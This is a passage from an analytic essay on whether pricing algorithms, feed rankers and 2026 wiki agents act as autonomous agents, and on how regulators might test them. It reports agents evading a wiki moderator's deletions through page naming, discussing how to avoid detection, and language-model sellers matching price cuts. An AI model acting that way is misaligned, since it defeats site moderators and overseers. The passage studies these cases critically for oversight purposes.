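| Feed ranking | Learned predictions, often with written weights | Yes, to users' clicks, but no known strategy towards them | Probably after retraining, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Largely, engagement |
| Language-model sellers | Learned, then directed by a prompt | Mostly no, though GPT-5.2 and some trained models matched cuts | Little in the small model tested, otherwise unknown | Poorly, a new currency disrupted some | Yes, profit |
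| 2026 wiki agents | Learned, then given a task | Yes, at least once | Some sign of it, but no controlled test | Unknown | The aim probably, the means no |

Some of the unknowns would be easy to resolve with access. A petrol authority could ask the software supplier whether the program learns, and run it in a simulated market with different customers. Testing feed ranking would be much harder because it would require the deployed system and a realistic model of its users.

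The wiki agents come closest to supporting the claim that such systems are autonomous agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, relaying a Reuters report, quotes an agent's message from 19 June. The agent wrote that the moderator seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and directed others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", which an alphabetical sweep would reach last. The agent seems to have inferred how deletions worked and changed its behaviour in response, which is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for.

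Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who read some of the messages, compared them to those of an underground network bent on a mission. Dennett's account permits that description if it helps predict what the agents did next. But the mission could have been to finish the timed task. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether any agents kept posting after submitting their answers. It could also rerun the task with copied answers worth nothing. If the posts then stopped, the task would explain them. If agents kept maintaining the pages with nothing left to gain, that would be much stronger evidence that they had their own aim.

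### The claim that hidden agents already act online

The strongest form of the agent claim is that autonomous agents are already active on the internet and nobody has detected them. A language-model agent needs computing power, so it should leave a bill that no operator can account for, or traces of a stolen account. If it has an aim of its own, it should stay active after any assigned task is over and pursue the same aim on different sites. If it protects that aim, it should return by another route when blocked. An investigator would also have to rule out ordinary spam, forgotten scripts and human fraud, which can leave some of the same traces.

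People sometimes treat the lack of traces as a sign that the agents are good at hiding. Bayes' rule shows why this cannot work. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 10 per cent, and a search would miss such agents 70 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.07.

If the agents could hide from every search, finding nothing would leave the probability at 10 per cent. An empty search can never raise it, because finding nothing is at least as likely when there are no agents as when there are. No one could test a claim that the agents are perfectly hidden.

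The 2026 cases do make part of the claim more plausible. Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity on the German wiki as undetected until late August. That is a little too strong, since the moderator was already deleting pages in June, although outsiders didn't work out who had made them until August. According to Outlook Business, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

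The Wikimedia Foundation had similar difficulty. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes the foundation's investigation, which began after other organisations had reported incidents. The foundation stressed that the agents' activity on its sites was hard to attribute, and it focused on agents operated by OpenAI, so it could easily have missed those of other companies. More episodes of this kind have probably gone unnoticed.

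However, an agent that nobody has noticed is not necessarily autonomous. The wiki agents had an operator that started them and gave them a task. Wikimedia found no evidence that agents used its systems to coordinate. The German wiki's agents did discuss how to avoid detection, but Outlook Business also reports that around half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, which would have made them easier to notice. Careless agents are the easiest to find, so the known cases cannot show how well others might hide, or whether any others exist.

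### Whether regulators need to know the cause

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should judge conduct rather than cognition. They point out that competition authorities enforce the law even though they cannot verify whether executives keep prices high through strategic reasoning or habits learned from experience. Firms that use language models understand the models' inner workings no better than researchers do. A rule requiring proof of a machine's intentions would therefore be very hard to enforce and could reward firms for knowing as little as possible about their software.

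This is a good argument against making a firm's liability depend on whether its program is an agent. The word can also mislead lawyers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that computer scientists use "agent" for a tool that extends what people can do, whereas in law an agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. Neither meaning suggests that an operator stops being responsible when its program acts unexpectedly.

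The cause still matters when a regulator chooses a remedy. A firm can quickly rewrite a fixed rule, but a learned policy may need retraining, and the new version could learn the same behavior again. Keppo and colleagues found that language-model sellers respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A Q-learning program cannot read such an instruction, so its designers would have to change the reward, the available prices or the training.

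The dispute is partly about what counts as "conduct". Two of Tran and Yu's trained models lead to the same prices for customers, but one matches a rival's price cuts and the other ignores them. The models are identical if conduct means only the prices customers pay. If it also includes how a program would respond to a price cut, a regulator can tell them apart with a deviation test, without deciding whether either has a mind. The same approach would work for agents on public websites. An authority could require a company to show that its agents stop when their task ends and stay out of sites that block them, regardless of why they might do otherwise.
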